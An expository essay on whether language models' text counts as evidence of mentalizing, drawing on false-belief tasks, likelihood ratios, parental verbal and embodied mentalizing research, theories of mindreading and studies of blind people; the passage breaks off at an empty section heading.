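# Whether Language Models' Text Is Evidence of Mentalizing

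## What mentalizing is and what it takes for text to be evidence of it

Mentalizing is the interpretation of behaviour, one's own or another person's, in terms of mental states such as beliefs, desires and feelings. A woman mentalizes when she sees her neighbour patting his pockets at his front door and concludes that he thinks he has lost his keys. So does a father who slows his movements when his baby stiffens in his arms, even if he puts nothing into words. People also mentalize in language, such as when they explain to a friend why someone left a party early. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluent text that explains characters' motives, predicts what a mistaken person will do and comments on a user's feelings. Researchers disagree about whether such text is evidence that the models reason about minds.

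### Where the terms come from

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them helps predict what others will do.

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videos of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. After each video, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted and knew, but they admitted that a simpler explanation was possible. Sarah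 had spent her life reaching for things, and might just have been completing a familiar sequence. The results fit both explanations, so they moved on to less familiar problems, such as an actor shivering beside a broken heater.

"Mentalization" has a clinical history, and accounts of its origin conflict. Jensen, Høgenhaug and colleagues (2021), in *Mentalizing Bodies*, credit the word to the psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy and his colleagues, who worked with patients with borderline personality disorder. The word is probably older. *Deficits of Affect Mentalization in Patients with Drug Addiction* credits Pierre Marty, who studied psychosomatic illness in the 1970s. Elliot Jurist, who edited a book on mentalization with Fonagy, goes back further in *Mental(izing) Health*, written under the name elliot4cc. He finds one root among French psychosomatic thinkers of the 1950s and 1960s, who thought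 mentalization began in bodily experience, and another among cognitive psychologists of the 1970s and 1980s, who used the word to mean making sense of other people's minds. In his account, Fonagy's group joined the two and asked how the ability develops.

The group's approach grew out of the London Parent–Child project. *Systematic Review on Mentalization as Key Factor in Psychotherapy* reports that the project looked at how mothers spoke in interviews about their own childhoods. Psychologists still rate mentalizing from interview transcripts. Speech has therefore served as evidence of mentalizing for decades, but the speakers were always people whom everyone already assumed had minds and understood others at least a little.

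*Mentalized affectivity in a nutshell* quotes Anthony Bateman and Fonagy's broad definition of mentalizing, which covers interpreting oneself and others, implicitly or explicitly, in terms of needs and feelings as well as beliefs and reasons. *Beyond Theory of Mind*, a 2026 article on autism, also treats mentalization as broader than theory of mind. Experimental psychologists still usually call their tests of mentalizing "theory of mind" tests, and most of these concern what someone else believes.

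### Four axes

In mentalization-based treatment, a psychotherapy, Bateman and Fonagy describe mentalizing along four axes, each with two poles. *The Mentalizing Approach to Psychopathology* reports research that associates mental disorders with different imbalances along these axes.

Mentalizing varies along four axes, the first of which runs from implicit to explicit. Suppose a man makes a joke at dinner and his friend's face falls. He lowers his voice at once, without deciding to, which is implicit mentalizing. On the way home he works out that she must have taken the joke as a remark about her divorce, and this slow, deliberate thought is explicit mentalizing. The self–other axis concerns whose mind he is thinking about. He may ask why he made the joke and realise that he was nervous, or he may ask what she made of it. The cognitive–affective axis runs from knowing that she believes he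 was mocking her to feeling some of her hurt. The internal–external axis concerns what he bases his understanding on. Her silence and folded arms are external cues. If he starts instead from what he knows of her past year and imagines how the joke sounded to her, he is working from the internal side.

A written account of the evening could describe every one of these poles. The lowered voice, though, would enter it only as a description.

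Psychologists have no settled contrast between "embodied" and "descriptive" mentalizing that would combine the axes into one. Their established contrasts are implicit versus explicit and nonverbal versus verbal. Many writers treat these as the same contrast because explicit mentalizing is, as Fonagy and Bateman put it, "typically verbal", but the two don't always coincide. Jensen and colleagues analysed videos of psychotherapy in which therapists deliberately acted out a situation through posture, facial expression and breathing, and they argue that this was explicit mentalizing without words. In *Exploring Paternal Mentalization Among Fathers of Toddlers Through a Clay-Sculpting Task*, some of what the fathers said was automatic and unreflective, so it was both verbal and implicit.

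Research on parents does use the term "embodied." Gagné, Lemelin and Tarabulsy (2023), in *Mother-infant interaction context matters for verbal and non-verbal parental mentalization*, apply it to the way a parent's movements adjust to an infant's, which they consider alongside the parent's spoken comments. The nearest source for "descriptive" is Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models*. They distinguish mentalization as a function, which they call experiential and embodied, from mentalization as a linguistic form, which they call descriptive and explicit. Working out a friend's motives by talking them through doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is both a mental process and a verbal one. "Descriptive mentalizing" is a useful label for reasoning of this kind, where someone reasons about mental states in words or puts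 that reasoning into words.

### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind uses a story about someone who is mistaken. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The test question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes back.

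The right answer is the cupboard. To reach it by reasoning about Maxi's mind, a child has to notice that he did not see the move, infer that he still believes the chocolate is in the cupboard, and predict his action from that belief instead of from the facts. The test works only if the belief is false, because if the mother had left the chocolate alone, a child who ignored Maxi's mind and named the chocolate's actual location would also be right. Four- and five-year-olds often say "the cupboard", while younger children tend to say "the drawer".

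Even so, a correct answer doesn't show how the child reached it. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes a suggestion that infants follow a rule of behaviour such as "people go to where they last saw something". A child could use this rule to predict that Maxi will go to the cupboard, without considering what Maxi believes.

Some researchers try to detect the difference by asking for reasons. Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children*, told 74 children stories of this type, including one about a boy looking for his gloves. A child who knew where the gloves really were earned one point for saying where the boy would look. The explanation "because that's where he thinks they are" earned another point, while "because that's where he left them" earned half a point. This scoring is sensible for children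 but works badly for a language model, because human writing is full of explanations that use the word "thinks", and a model can learn to give them along with the answers.

### How a language model is trained

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first gather an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "Maxi will look for his chocolate in the", it might give "cupboard" a probability of 0.7 and "drawer" 0.2. If the real text continues with "cupboard", training adjusts the numbers so that "cupboard" would get a higher probability next time, and repeats this across the whole collection. In the second stage, developers adapt the model for conversation by training it on examples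 of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

Next-token training closely resembles completing familiar sequences, which Premack and Woodruff offered as the rival explanation for Sarah's choices. The resemblance does not settle how a trained model gets its answers, because training rewards the right continuation however the network arrives at it. The training text probably includes Maxi's story and many retellings of it, often with the solution attached, so a network could do well on them by storing common patterns of wording. A network that kept track of what each character had seen would also do well, and would have an advantage on new stories. Premack and Woodruff thought language was the clearest case where generalizing from familiar sequences could not be enough, since people produce and understand sentences with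 new structures. Language models constantly produce such sentences, so either Premack and Woodruff underrated what learning from sequences can do, or the models have learned something more like rules.

### Form, reasoning and feeling

Suppose a model writes, "He is angry because he thinks you forgot him." A reader might draw any of three conclusions from this, and people often fail to distinguish them.

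The most modest conclusion is that the text has the form of mentalizing. Epifani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic reflectivity" for model text in which clinicians recognise this form, without making any claim about inner states. A stronger conclusion is that the system reasons about mental states, meaning that it represents what a person believes, keeps that belief separate from what is true, and uses it to explain or predict what the person does. The third is that the system experiences something, perhaps sympathy.

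Any of these can be true without the others. A printed transcript of a therapy session has the form of mentalizing but does no reasoning. If Premack and Woodruff were right, Sarah reasoned about the actor's purpose without producing any text. A newborn feels hunger long before it can reason about anyone's beliefs. A program that logs which version of a report each employee last opened, and warns when one of them is about to quote an outdated figure, does rudimentary reasoning about what people know, though few people would suppose that it feels anything.

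Both users and sceptics can confuse fluent form, experience and reasoning about beliefs. A user who finds a reply comforting may take its form as a sign of feeling. A sceptic may argue that a model cannot reason about beliefs because it has no body or feelings. That follows only if such reasoning depends on having them, and theories of how people understand one another differ on whether it does. The main question about models' text is whether it is evidence of reasoning about beliefs. Fluent form is easy to observe, and experience is very hard to test for through the writing of a system that has learned from people's descriptions of their experiences. Whether a system tracks beliefs, however, affects which answers it should get right.

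### Evidence as a ratio

Text supports the claim that a system reasons about minds to the extent that the text is more probable if the claim is true than if some rival explanation is. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{the system tracks mental states})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{it relies on familiar wording})}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio of 1 means the text is no evidence either way. The odds of the claim after seeing the text are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

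Two tests, with scores invented for illustration, show the difference. In the first, the model answers questions about stories that closely follow the textbook version of Maxi's. A system that tracks beliefs gets 95 per cent right, and a system that relies on familiar wording gets 90 per cent. In the second, a tester has rewritten the stories so that familiar wording doesn't help, and a system that relies on it gets 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing between two places.

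| Invented example | Correct if it tracks beliefs | Correct if it relies on wording | Ratio for one correct answer | Ratio for ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook stories | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | about 1.7 |
| Rewritten stories | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | about 600 |

The last column is the single-answer ratio raised to the tenth power. Someone who initially gave the tracking hypothesis a 20 per cent chance against its rival (odds of 1 to 4) would raise that to about 30 per cent after a perfect score on ten textbook stories, and to over 99 per cent after a perfect score on ten rewritten ones. Matching that second result with textbook stories would take nearly 120 correct answers in a row. With nine right and one wrong, the textbook ratio drops to about 0.8, slight evidence against tracking, while the ratio for the rewritten stories is still about 32.

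So a high score can be weak evidence of mentalizing. Sarah's 21 out of 24 is another example. Chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand tries, which rules out guessing, but an animal completing familiar sequences would also have scored well.

The multiplication also assumes that the ten answers are independent. One shortcut may solve all ten retellings of Maxi's story with new names and objects. In the extreme case, where the first answer determines the other nine, ten correct answers to the rewritten stories give a ratio of 1.9 rather than 600. The two hypotheses are also compatible. Premack and Woodruff expected people to rely on association in familiar situations and on theory in new ones, and a model could similarly answer Maxi's story from memory but track beliefs in a new story.

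Finally, the ratio depends on which rival explanation goes in the denominator. Suppose Maxi looks through the kitchen window and sees his mother move the chocolate from the cupboard to the drawer. He will now look in the drawer, and a system that relies on the wording of the usual story may wrongly say "the cupboard". But a system that uses the rule that people look where they last saw something would answer correctly, so this story doesn't rule out that explanation. Suppose instead that Maxi doesn't see the move, but his sister phones and wrongly tells him that the chocolate is in the fridge, and he believes her. A system that tracks his belief would say "the fridge", one that uses the last-seen rule would say "the cupboard", and one that goes by where the chocolate really is would say "the drawer". A system that just names the place mentioned most recently would say "the fridge" too, so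 a careful tester would also vary the order in which the story mentions the three places.

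## How psychologists separate mentalizing through the body from mentalizing in words

Psychologists measure how well people mentalize in words by scoring transcripts of what they say. They measure how well parents mentalize through the body by watching silent videos of the parents playing with their babies. A few research groups have used both methods on the same mothers, which lets them check how well a mother's talk about minds predicts how she physically responds to her baby.

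### Scoring what people say

The main measure for adults is the Reflective Functioning Scale, where "reflective functioning" means mentalizing as it shows in what a person says. *Reflective-Functioning Manual* (Fonagy, Target and colleagues, 1998) explains how to apply the scale to the Adult Attachment Interview, in which people talk about their childhood and their parents. Some questions ask for an explanation in terms of minds, such as why the person's parents behaved as they did. Raters score each answer to these questions and then the interview as a whole, from −1 to 9. Hostile responses to the questions or bizarre explanations score −1. A score of 1 means that mental states hardly come up, 5 means ordinary but explicit reflection, and 9 means an exceptionally full account of how people's thoughts and feelings affected one another.

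Raters look for signs that a speaker knows that minds are hard to read, tries to work out why someone behaved as they did, and sees that feelings and understanding change as people grow up. They also credit speakers who keep track of what the interviewer doesn't know. Two invented answers to the question about parents' behaviour show the range of responses.

> "They had the bakery, and there were five of us in three rooms. Everybody on our street lived like that."

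> "My father used to leave the room when I cried. I thought I disgusted him, so I learned to hide it. Now I suspect he was frightened, because his brother had just died and he couldn't stand to see anyone else upset. He may even have believed I was fine, since I never let him see."

The first answer would score about 1 because, although it may be a good explanation, it doesn't describe anyone's thoughts or feelings. The second would probably score 7 or more. The speaker explains what caused her childhood belief and what it led to, shows how hiding her tears may have misled her father in turn, and acknowledges that she is guessing about him.

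Counting words such as "think" and "feel" could not replace the raters' judgment. Fonagy and colleagues point out that people say "I think" all the time without having thought about anything, and that "I was angry" reports a feeling without reflecting on it. They tell raters to give no credit for clichés, because a speaker can learn a whole phrase by rote, and they suggest a score of 3 for an insight that seems to come from a therapist or a family legend. Raters cannot independently check whether the father really was frightened, so they can only judge whether the account is specific, plausible and consistent with the rest of the interview.

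Researchers who study parents of babies often use a different verbal measure, called mind-mindedness. In the procedure described in *Mind-Mindedness Coding Manual* (Meins and Fernyhough, 2015), a mother plays with her baby on camera, typically for twenty minutes, and the researchers transcribe everything she says. Coders pick out her comments on what the baby wants, thinks or feels, and anything she says on the baby's behalf. They count "You want the spoon" but not "What do you think?", because the question names no particular state of mind.

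The coders then go back to the video to judge whether each comment fits. "You're bored with that" is apt if the baby has just pushed the toy away, and "non-attuned" if he is still happily banging it on the floor. Nobody could tell which from the transcript alone. Each kind of comment gets its own score, usually as a proportion of everything the mother said. Mind-mindedness therefore tests accuracy in a way that the interview doesn't.

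Meins, Fernyhough and colleagues (2012), in *Mind-mindedness as a multidimensional construct*, followed 206 mothers and infants. The mothers' apt and non-attuned comments at eight months each helped to predict how secure the infant's attachment was at fifteen months. Psychologists usually assess attachment by watching how a child reacts when the mother briefly leaves a room and comes back. A secure child uses her as a source of comfort.

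Still, a mother can read her baby correctly without responding well. Meins and Fernyhough describe a woman with severe mental illness whose baby was absorbed in the strap of its seat and kept ignoring her. She correctly remarked that the baby was fascinated by the strap, but in an irritated voice. Her comment counts as apt even though it did not improve the interaction.

### Watching with the sound off

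Shai and Belsky (2011), in *When Words Just Won't Do*, proposed a measure of what such scores leave out. They define parental embodied mentalizing as the parent's capacity to grasp the infant's mental states implicitly from the way the infant's whole body moves, and to adjust his or her own movements accordingly. A father who senses that his daughter has had enough of being bounced, but keeps bouncing her, does only the first.

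Coders watch how people move more than what they do. They note direction (whether a body opens towards something or shrinks away from it), muscle tension and speed. Above all, they look for repair after a mismatch between parent and baby. Mismatches are normal. Shai and Belsky cite research in which mothers and infants were coordinated for less than 30 per cent of their face-to-face interaction in the first year. A parent with a high score may also misjudge the baby, but notices and changes course.

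Their main example is a video of a mother tickling her six-month-old son. He smiles and giggles, and most observers would call the scene playful. But when she leans in, he pulls his arms and legs towards his middle and his muscles tighten, and when she leans back, he twists away from her. She presses his arms to the floor and carries on. Eventually he stiffens and cries until she picks him up. A transcript would leave out nearly all of this, and a coder who looked only at his face would miss it too.

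Shai and Belsky warn against assigning fixed meanings to movements, because a fast movement can express excitement or agitation. They judge whether a parent's adjustment suited the infant by how the infant responds next. Suppose a mother thrusts a rattle at her baby's chest and the baby shrinks back. If she slows down and moves the rattle away, and the baby then reaches for it, coders take the reaching as evidence that her adjustment suited the baby.

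Shai and Belsky (2017), in *Parental embodied mentalizing*, applied the method to ten-minute videos of 200 American mothers with their six-month-olds. Coders divided each video into exchanges of at least three moves, described the movements, rated each exchange, and then gave the mother an overall score from 1 to 9. On 44 of the videos, three coders' overall scores correlated at 0.87 on average with Shai's, so people can learn to apply the method consistently. Higher scores predicted secure attachment. At four and a half years they also predicted better language and fewer behaviour problems, even after Shai and Belsky controlled for an established measure of maternal sensitivity. These later effects were small, with a difference of one standard deviation in the mother's score corresponding to a difference of 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations in the child's.

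Shai and Belsky argue that verbal measures would miss mentalizing through the body, partly because a six-month-old baby can't follow what its mother says about its wishes, let alone what she tells an interviewer. Her words therefore can't explain how her understanding reaches the baby. Parents may also be unable to report what they do. In research that Shai and Belsky cite, parents responded to signals such as a baby flexing its fists but had trouble explaining their responses when asked.

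They also argue that a person can understand minds and still treat people badly. People with psychopathy, they write, show no significant deficits in mentalizing, and their problem has more to do with a lack of concern for those they harm. This is a good reason to measure behaviour separately from mentalizing. It also suggests that verbal mentalizing isn't just a by-product of responding well to others, because these people evidently mentalize without responding very well to others.

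A mother could score well on the embodied measure by learning to slow down whenever a baby turns away, without representing what the baby wants, just as a child could get Maxi's story right by following a rule of behaviour. Shai and Belsky acknowledge that observable movement gives no direct access to the mental process behind it. Their evidence shows that coders can measure responsive movement reliably and that it matters for children, but it is less certain that all of it counts as mentalizing.

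### The same mothers, measured both ways

If talking about minds and responding to them with the body came from a single ability, mothers who scored well on one measure should usually score well on the other. Shai and Meins (2018), in *Parental Embodied Mentalizing and its Relation to Mind-Mindedness, Sensitivity, and Attachment Security*, tested this with 206 mothers of eight-month-olds. Mothers who made more apt comments about their baby's mind tended to have higher embodied scores, but the number of non-attuned comments was unrelated to those scores. A 2023 review by Gagné and colleagues gives the correlation with apt comments as 0.28. The two scores therefore share about 8 per cent of their variation, so a mother's apt comments only weakly predict her embodied score.

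Both measures helped to predict attachment at fifteen months. Even after Shai and Meins controlled for both kinds of comment, embodied scores distinguished secure infants from avoidant ones, who tend to ignore the mother when she returns. The embodied scores must therefore contain some information about the relationship that the comments lack.

Interviews produced a similar result. Shai, Dollberg and Szepsenwol (2017), in *The importance of parental verbal and embodied mentalizing in shaping parental experiences*, interviewed 68 mothers of three-month-olds to rate their reflective functioning, then scored how they moved with their babies. The two scores had a correlation of 0.29. Only the movement score was associated with lower parental stress, apparently because mothers who scored higher also reported better cooperation with the other parent. But the researchers collected all the data at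 about the same time, so it is just as possible that having less stress and more help makes it easier for a mother to move responsively.

The weakest correlation between interview and embodied scores, 0.11, comes from *Trust me! Parental embodied mentalizing predicts infant cognitive and language development* (Shai, Laor Black and colleagues, 2022), which used data from an English trial of psychotherapy for mothers with mental health problems and their babies. The correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results. Even with 60 mothers, an observed correlation of 0.11 would be compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.35.

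The twelve-month follow-up analysis included thirty-nine of these mothers and their children. Embodied scores predicted the children's language, with a standardized coefficient of 0.53, while the coefficient for interview scores was 0.18 and not significant. This is surprising, since one might expect mothers who talk well about minds to have children who talk well. Shai and colleagues suggest that babies learn more readily from adults who respond to them as having minds, but their study could not test this explanation.

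The 0.53 is probably too high. The analysis used nine predictors for fewer than forty children, and in the 200 American families the corresponding coefficient for language was 0.17. The analysis also does not rule out an effect of verbal mentalizing, because a sample this small would often miss a moderate one. Shai and colleagues describe embodied mentalizing as a marginal predictor of cognitive development, but its coefficient was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

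Correlations describe a whole group, so they can hide mothers who are good at one kind of mentalizing and poor at the other. Gagné, Shai and colleagues (2025), in *Verbal and nonverbal parental mentalizing profiles*, looked for such mothers among 412 from Canada, Britain and Israel. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of scores, and settled on four groups.

| Group | Mothers | Apt comments (average) | Non-attuned comments (average) | Embodied score (1 to 7) | Infants with insecure attachment |
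|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 90 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Low | 149 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 32% |
| High | 131 | 13.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 15% |
| Inconsistent | 42 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 60% |

The 42 mothers in the inconsistent group moved responsively and made many apt comments, but they also made comments that misread their babies far more often than mothers in the other groups, so good embodied mentalizing evidently doesn't guarantee accurate talk. Their infants were the most likely to be insecurely attached, although the researchers measured attachment only in Canada and Britain.

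The two lowest groups had nearly the same embodied scores, yet one made more than four times as many apt comments as the other. These are raw counts, so part of the gap may come from how long the play sessions lasted and how much the mothers talked overall. Even so, mothers whose movements get the same score can differ a good deal in what they say about their babies' minds.

No group combined the most apt talk with poor embodied mentalizing, the pattern that would matter most for language models. This is only weak evidence that such people don't exist, because the researchers preferred groups that contained more than 4 per cent of the sample and could easily have missed a dozen mothers of this kind.

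These results suggest that the two abilities overlap but are partly separate. In a study of 107 young Canadian mothers, Gagné and colleagues also found that embodied mentalizing scores were related to the mother's age, education, anxiety and warmth, while mind-mindedness was related to her beliefs about her effectiveness as a parent.

The evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests. The four-group analysis reuses data from the British mothers in the 2018 study and from the 107 Canadian mothers. Shai, who devised the embodied measure, co-wrote most of this research. All the participants were mothers with babies, and words matter unusually little to a baby during play. The correlation might be higher among friends who can talk to each other, but these studies can't show whether it is.

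### Fluent talk without contact

Some people talk about minds at length and with great sophistication, but what they say is disconnected from what they feel or from what happened. Clinicians who work with mentalization call this pretend mode, or pseudomentalizing. The term "pretend mode" comes from children's play, in which a chair can be a ship as long as nobody tests the idea against reality. An adult in pretend mode similarly discusses feelings without testing the ideas against experience. A man might explain that his divorce "activated an abandonment pattern" which he and his wife were "co-creating", but be unable to describe one evening on which he felt abandoned.

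In their manual, Fonagy and colleagues call the reflective functioning in interviews like this "overly-analytical or hyperactive". They write that mentalizing spins "like a car wheel which has lost contact with ground". The explanations are long, full of jargon and sometimes contradictory. When the interviewer asks for more, the speaker elaborates further but gets no closer to an actual experience. Raters usually score such passages between 1 and 3, the same range as for people who say little about minds or talk about them in clichés.

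Fonagy and colleagues concede that short extracts from these interviews can be hard to tell from genuinely reflective ones, and that the difference emerges from the transcript as a whole. Raters look for a connection between general statements and particular events. If a woman says that her mother was "preoccupied with her own infantile needs", raters give no credit for that statement alone, but they do if she elsewhere describes, accurately and in detail, how her mother's neediness limited what her mother could do for her.

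This part of the manual is mostly clinical observation. Fonagy and colleagues proposed their categories of poor reflection tentatively, saying they had only limited evidence that the differences between the categories were psychologically important. They also noticed that people who talk this way about their parents can sometimes clearly describe the mental states of people they are less close to. Someone in pretend mode can therefore have a working ability to reason about minds but talk fluently about certain subjects without using it properly.

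So clinicians already doubt that fluent talk about minds is enough, even in people. They respond by examining more of what the person says and asking for particulars, which works because the person has a childhood to recall. A language model can invent detailed childhood memories as easily as it can write the jargon, and those details don't connect its general statements to anything that happened to it. A better check is to give the model the particulars of a situation and see whether what it writes about the people involved is right. Coders of mind-mindedness can check people's comments in a similar way because they have the situation on video.

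### From mothers to models

None of the verbal measures could establish that a language model mentalizes through the body. Among mothers, apt talk is a weak sign of responsive movement, and only because both come from someone who has spent months handling a baby. A model that only reads and writes text has no muscles to relax or movements to slow. It can write that a father should loosen his grip when his daughter stiffens, but this is descriptive mentalizing at most, because embodied mentalizing, as Shai and Belsky define it, would require loosening the grip.

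The studies of mothers give little support to the assumption that verbal mentalizing depends on embodied mentalizing. A sceptic needs this assumption to conclude that a language model cannot reason about minds in words because it lacks the embodied kind. If verbal mentalizing depended closely on embodied mentalizing, mothers' scores on the two should correlate much more strongly than 0.28. In a 2011 reply, *Parental embodied mentalizing*, Shai and Belsky also cited brain research as evidence that independent mechanisms support implicit and explicit mentalizing.

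But these findings don't refute the assumption either, because two abilities can operate separately in an adult even if one could never have developed without the other. Every mother in the studies, including those with the lowest embodied scores, had a lifetime of being held, startled and comforted to draw on when she talked about her child's feelings. Shai and Belsky themselves think that infants acquire their sense of having a mind through bodily exchanges with a parent. If all reasoning about minds has to begin that way, a system trained only on text could not have acquired it, however good its answers looked. Studies that compare adults who all had such exchanges as infants can't settle whether reasoning about minds has to begin with them.

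## What theories of understanding other people imply about text

Whether reasoning about minds has to begin with the body depends partly on how people understand one another. Philosophers and psychologists have rival accounts of this, and they disagree about how much a written explanation of someone's behaviour can show about its writer.

All these accounts have to explain ordinary cases like this one. Four friends are having dinner, and Tom mentions that he starts as head of design on Monday. Nadia, who works at the same firm and has been talking all evening, goes silent. Ruth knows that Nadia applied for the job. She concludes that Nadia is disappointed, and that until Tom spoke, Nadia thought the firm hadn't decided.

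### Principles about minds

According to theory theory, Ruth understands Nadia by using general principles about mental states. She knows that people tend to be disappointed when they learn they won't get something they wanted, and that disappointed people often go quiet. She combines these principles with what she knows about the application to infer how Nadia feels, perhaps without noticing that she has inferred anything.

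The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised November 2025) gives three minimal conditions for mindreading, the usual word for mentalizing in philosophy. A mindreader represents and attributes attitudes (at least belief and desire), represents and attributes their contents, and appreciates how attitudes relate to one another. Ruth meets all three conditions when she attributes to Nadia the belief that the job is still open and the desire for that job, and sees that Tom's news overturns the belief and frustrates the desire. None of these conditions mentions a body or requires Ruth to feel anything.

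Theory theorists disagree about where the principles come from. Some think people inherit a specialised mental mechanism, or module, with concepts such as belief built in. Others, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, think children work out a theory from evidence, as scientists do, and add the idea of a false belief at about four.

The best argument for theory theory is that it explains how people cope with unfamiliar situations. Ruth can apply general principles even if she has never wanted a promotion herself. A second argument, from the philosopher David Lewis, is that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from a network of common-sense claims that link mental states to one another and to behaviour, much as "electron" gets its meaning from physics.

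The main objection is that understanding people seldom feels like making inferences. Gallagher (2008) points out in *Understanding Others* that people don't usually find themselves trying to explain or predict what others do in everyday encounters. Theory theorists can reply that the inferences happen outside awareness. That may be true, but then introspection can't be evidence for or against the theory.

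Theory theory is the account most favourable to text. If understanding Nadia means applying principles that people can write down, a system could learn those principles by reading, and written reasoning that applied them well would be evidence that it had learned them. As with Maxi's story, the evidence would be stronger if the familiar answer no longer fitted. Suppose Nadia told Ruth last week that she had withdrawn her application and accepted a job elsewhere, and Tom doesn't know. Nadia now has little reason to be disappointed, but she may be dreading telling Tom that she is leaving his team. A writer who relied on the usual story would still call her disappointed.

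### Using one's own mind as a model

Simulation theorists think Ruth can do without most of these principles because she can experiment with her own mind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes three steps. Ruth first creates pretend states to match Nadia's, by imagining wanting the job and believing that it is still open. She then runs these states and Tom's news through her own psychological processes without acting on the result, which is something like disappointment and a wish to say nothing. Finally, she attributes this result to Nadia. She needs the concept of disappointment only for this last step, when she has to classify the result.

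This theory is economical because people already have the machinery for reacting to bad news and don't need to store a description of how it works. But they do have to correct for differences between themselves and others. If Ruth would have been relieved not to get the job, she has to keep her own preference out of the simulation.

Vittorio Gallese, a neuroscientist, defends a bodily version called embodied simulation. It draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. On this view, Ruth's brain automatically re-creates some of what Nadia is doing and feeling. *Thinking about seeing* (Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe, 2014) cites studies that fit this idea. Similar brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain, and dancers' motor areas respond more strongly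 to moves they have often performed. Gallese and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia conclude that people who lack the relevant states or processes cannot fully understand those states in others, because they have nothing suitable to reuse.

Gallagher doubts that mirror neurons simulate anything. Defenders of simulation theory originally defined simulation as using a model to understand something and pretending that one's own states belong to someone else. But mirror neurons respond automatically, and their activity doesn't distinguish one's own action from another person's. Some simulation theorists have therefore adopted a weaker definition, on which simulating someone just means matching their state. But people often understand states that they don't match. For example, Gallagher may recoil in disgust when he sees someone happily pick up an insect, but he still understands that the other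 person is enjoying it.

In Goldman's version of simulation theory, a sentence such as "Nadia is disappointed" reports only the last step, attributing a mental state to someone else. The sentence is evidence of simulation only if the writer has mental processes of its own to use in the earlier steps, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. A network trained to continue people's sentences may have to approximate how people react to bad news, but this would be closer to having a theory of other people than to using its own mind as a model.

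*Embodied simulation, body language, and symbolization* (Markova and Enache, 2026) argues that language models lack bodily resonance and so cannot replace the parts of psychotherapy that depend on it. The paper is theoretical and uses one clinical case and one conversation with an AI as illustrations. Even if it is right about what a therapist's body contributes, a model might still be able to work out what a patient believes.

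### What blind people know about seeing

Researchers can test whether people need to share an experience to understand it by studying those who have never had it. Koster-Hale and colleagues point out that someone blind from birth has never seen anything to simulate, so simulation theory predicts a limited or unreliable grasp of what sighted people experience. If people use a theory instead, a blind child could build a concept of sight from what others say and do. She would hear her mother talk about seeing a toy on the top shelf, and notice that sighted people react to things they haven't touched.

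Blind people know a lot about sight. Even young blind children know that people can see objects from a distance but not in the dark, and blind adults understand the difference between "peer", "gaze" and "gawk". Some researchers suspected that such words were "verbalisms", which blind people copy from the sighted without fully grasping their meaning. Sceptics suspect much the same of language models. Koster-Hale and colleagues accepted that blind people might describe sight as sighted people do without fully understanding it, so they compared the two groups' brain activity.

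They reanalysed scans from an earlier study, *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe, 2009). Participants listened to short stories about people who came to believe something by seeing or hearing, such as noticing a friend's worried face or worried voice. Other stories described bodily sensations such as hunger. In blind adults too, the brain regions that usually respond to stories about beliefs responded more to those stories than to stories about sensations.

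The same regions could still have been doing different things in the two groups, so the 2014 analysis compared fine-grained patterns of activity in nine adults blind from birth and thirteen sighted adults. In both groups, patterns in the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, differed between stories about seeing and stories about hearing.

Growing up without sight may still delay children's theory of mind. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which children heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending and then had to say what an absent friend would expect to hear. Sighted children reliably passed tests of this kind at about five, and blind children at nearly seven. In the paper's own study, twelve blind children did slightly worse than sighted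 children on questions about spoken stories. The paper concludes that vision helps theory of mind develop but isn't necessary for it.

Other studies suggest that language makes up for some of what blind children miss. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, found that totally blind children aged seven to ten scored lower on false-belief tasks than sighted children, but the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports no delay on suitable verbal tasks, although many of the children tested were old enough to have caught up. Differences in the causes of blindness may explain some of the disagreement. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites research that found delays in children whose blindness had neural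 causes, but not in those with damage to the eye alone.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people can reason only about experiences they have had themselves, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people need some experience to start from. Koster-Hale and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can combine similar experiences, so a blind person might build a rough equivalent of seeing from hearing and touch. Blind people have also been hungry, surprised and mistaken, while a model trained only on text has had no such experiences. The studies make it more plausible that words can teach someone about an experience they have never had. But blind people lack only one source of experience, so the studies can't show that words would be enough for a system with no experience at all.

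### Understanding within an encounter

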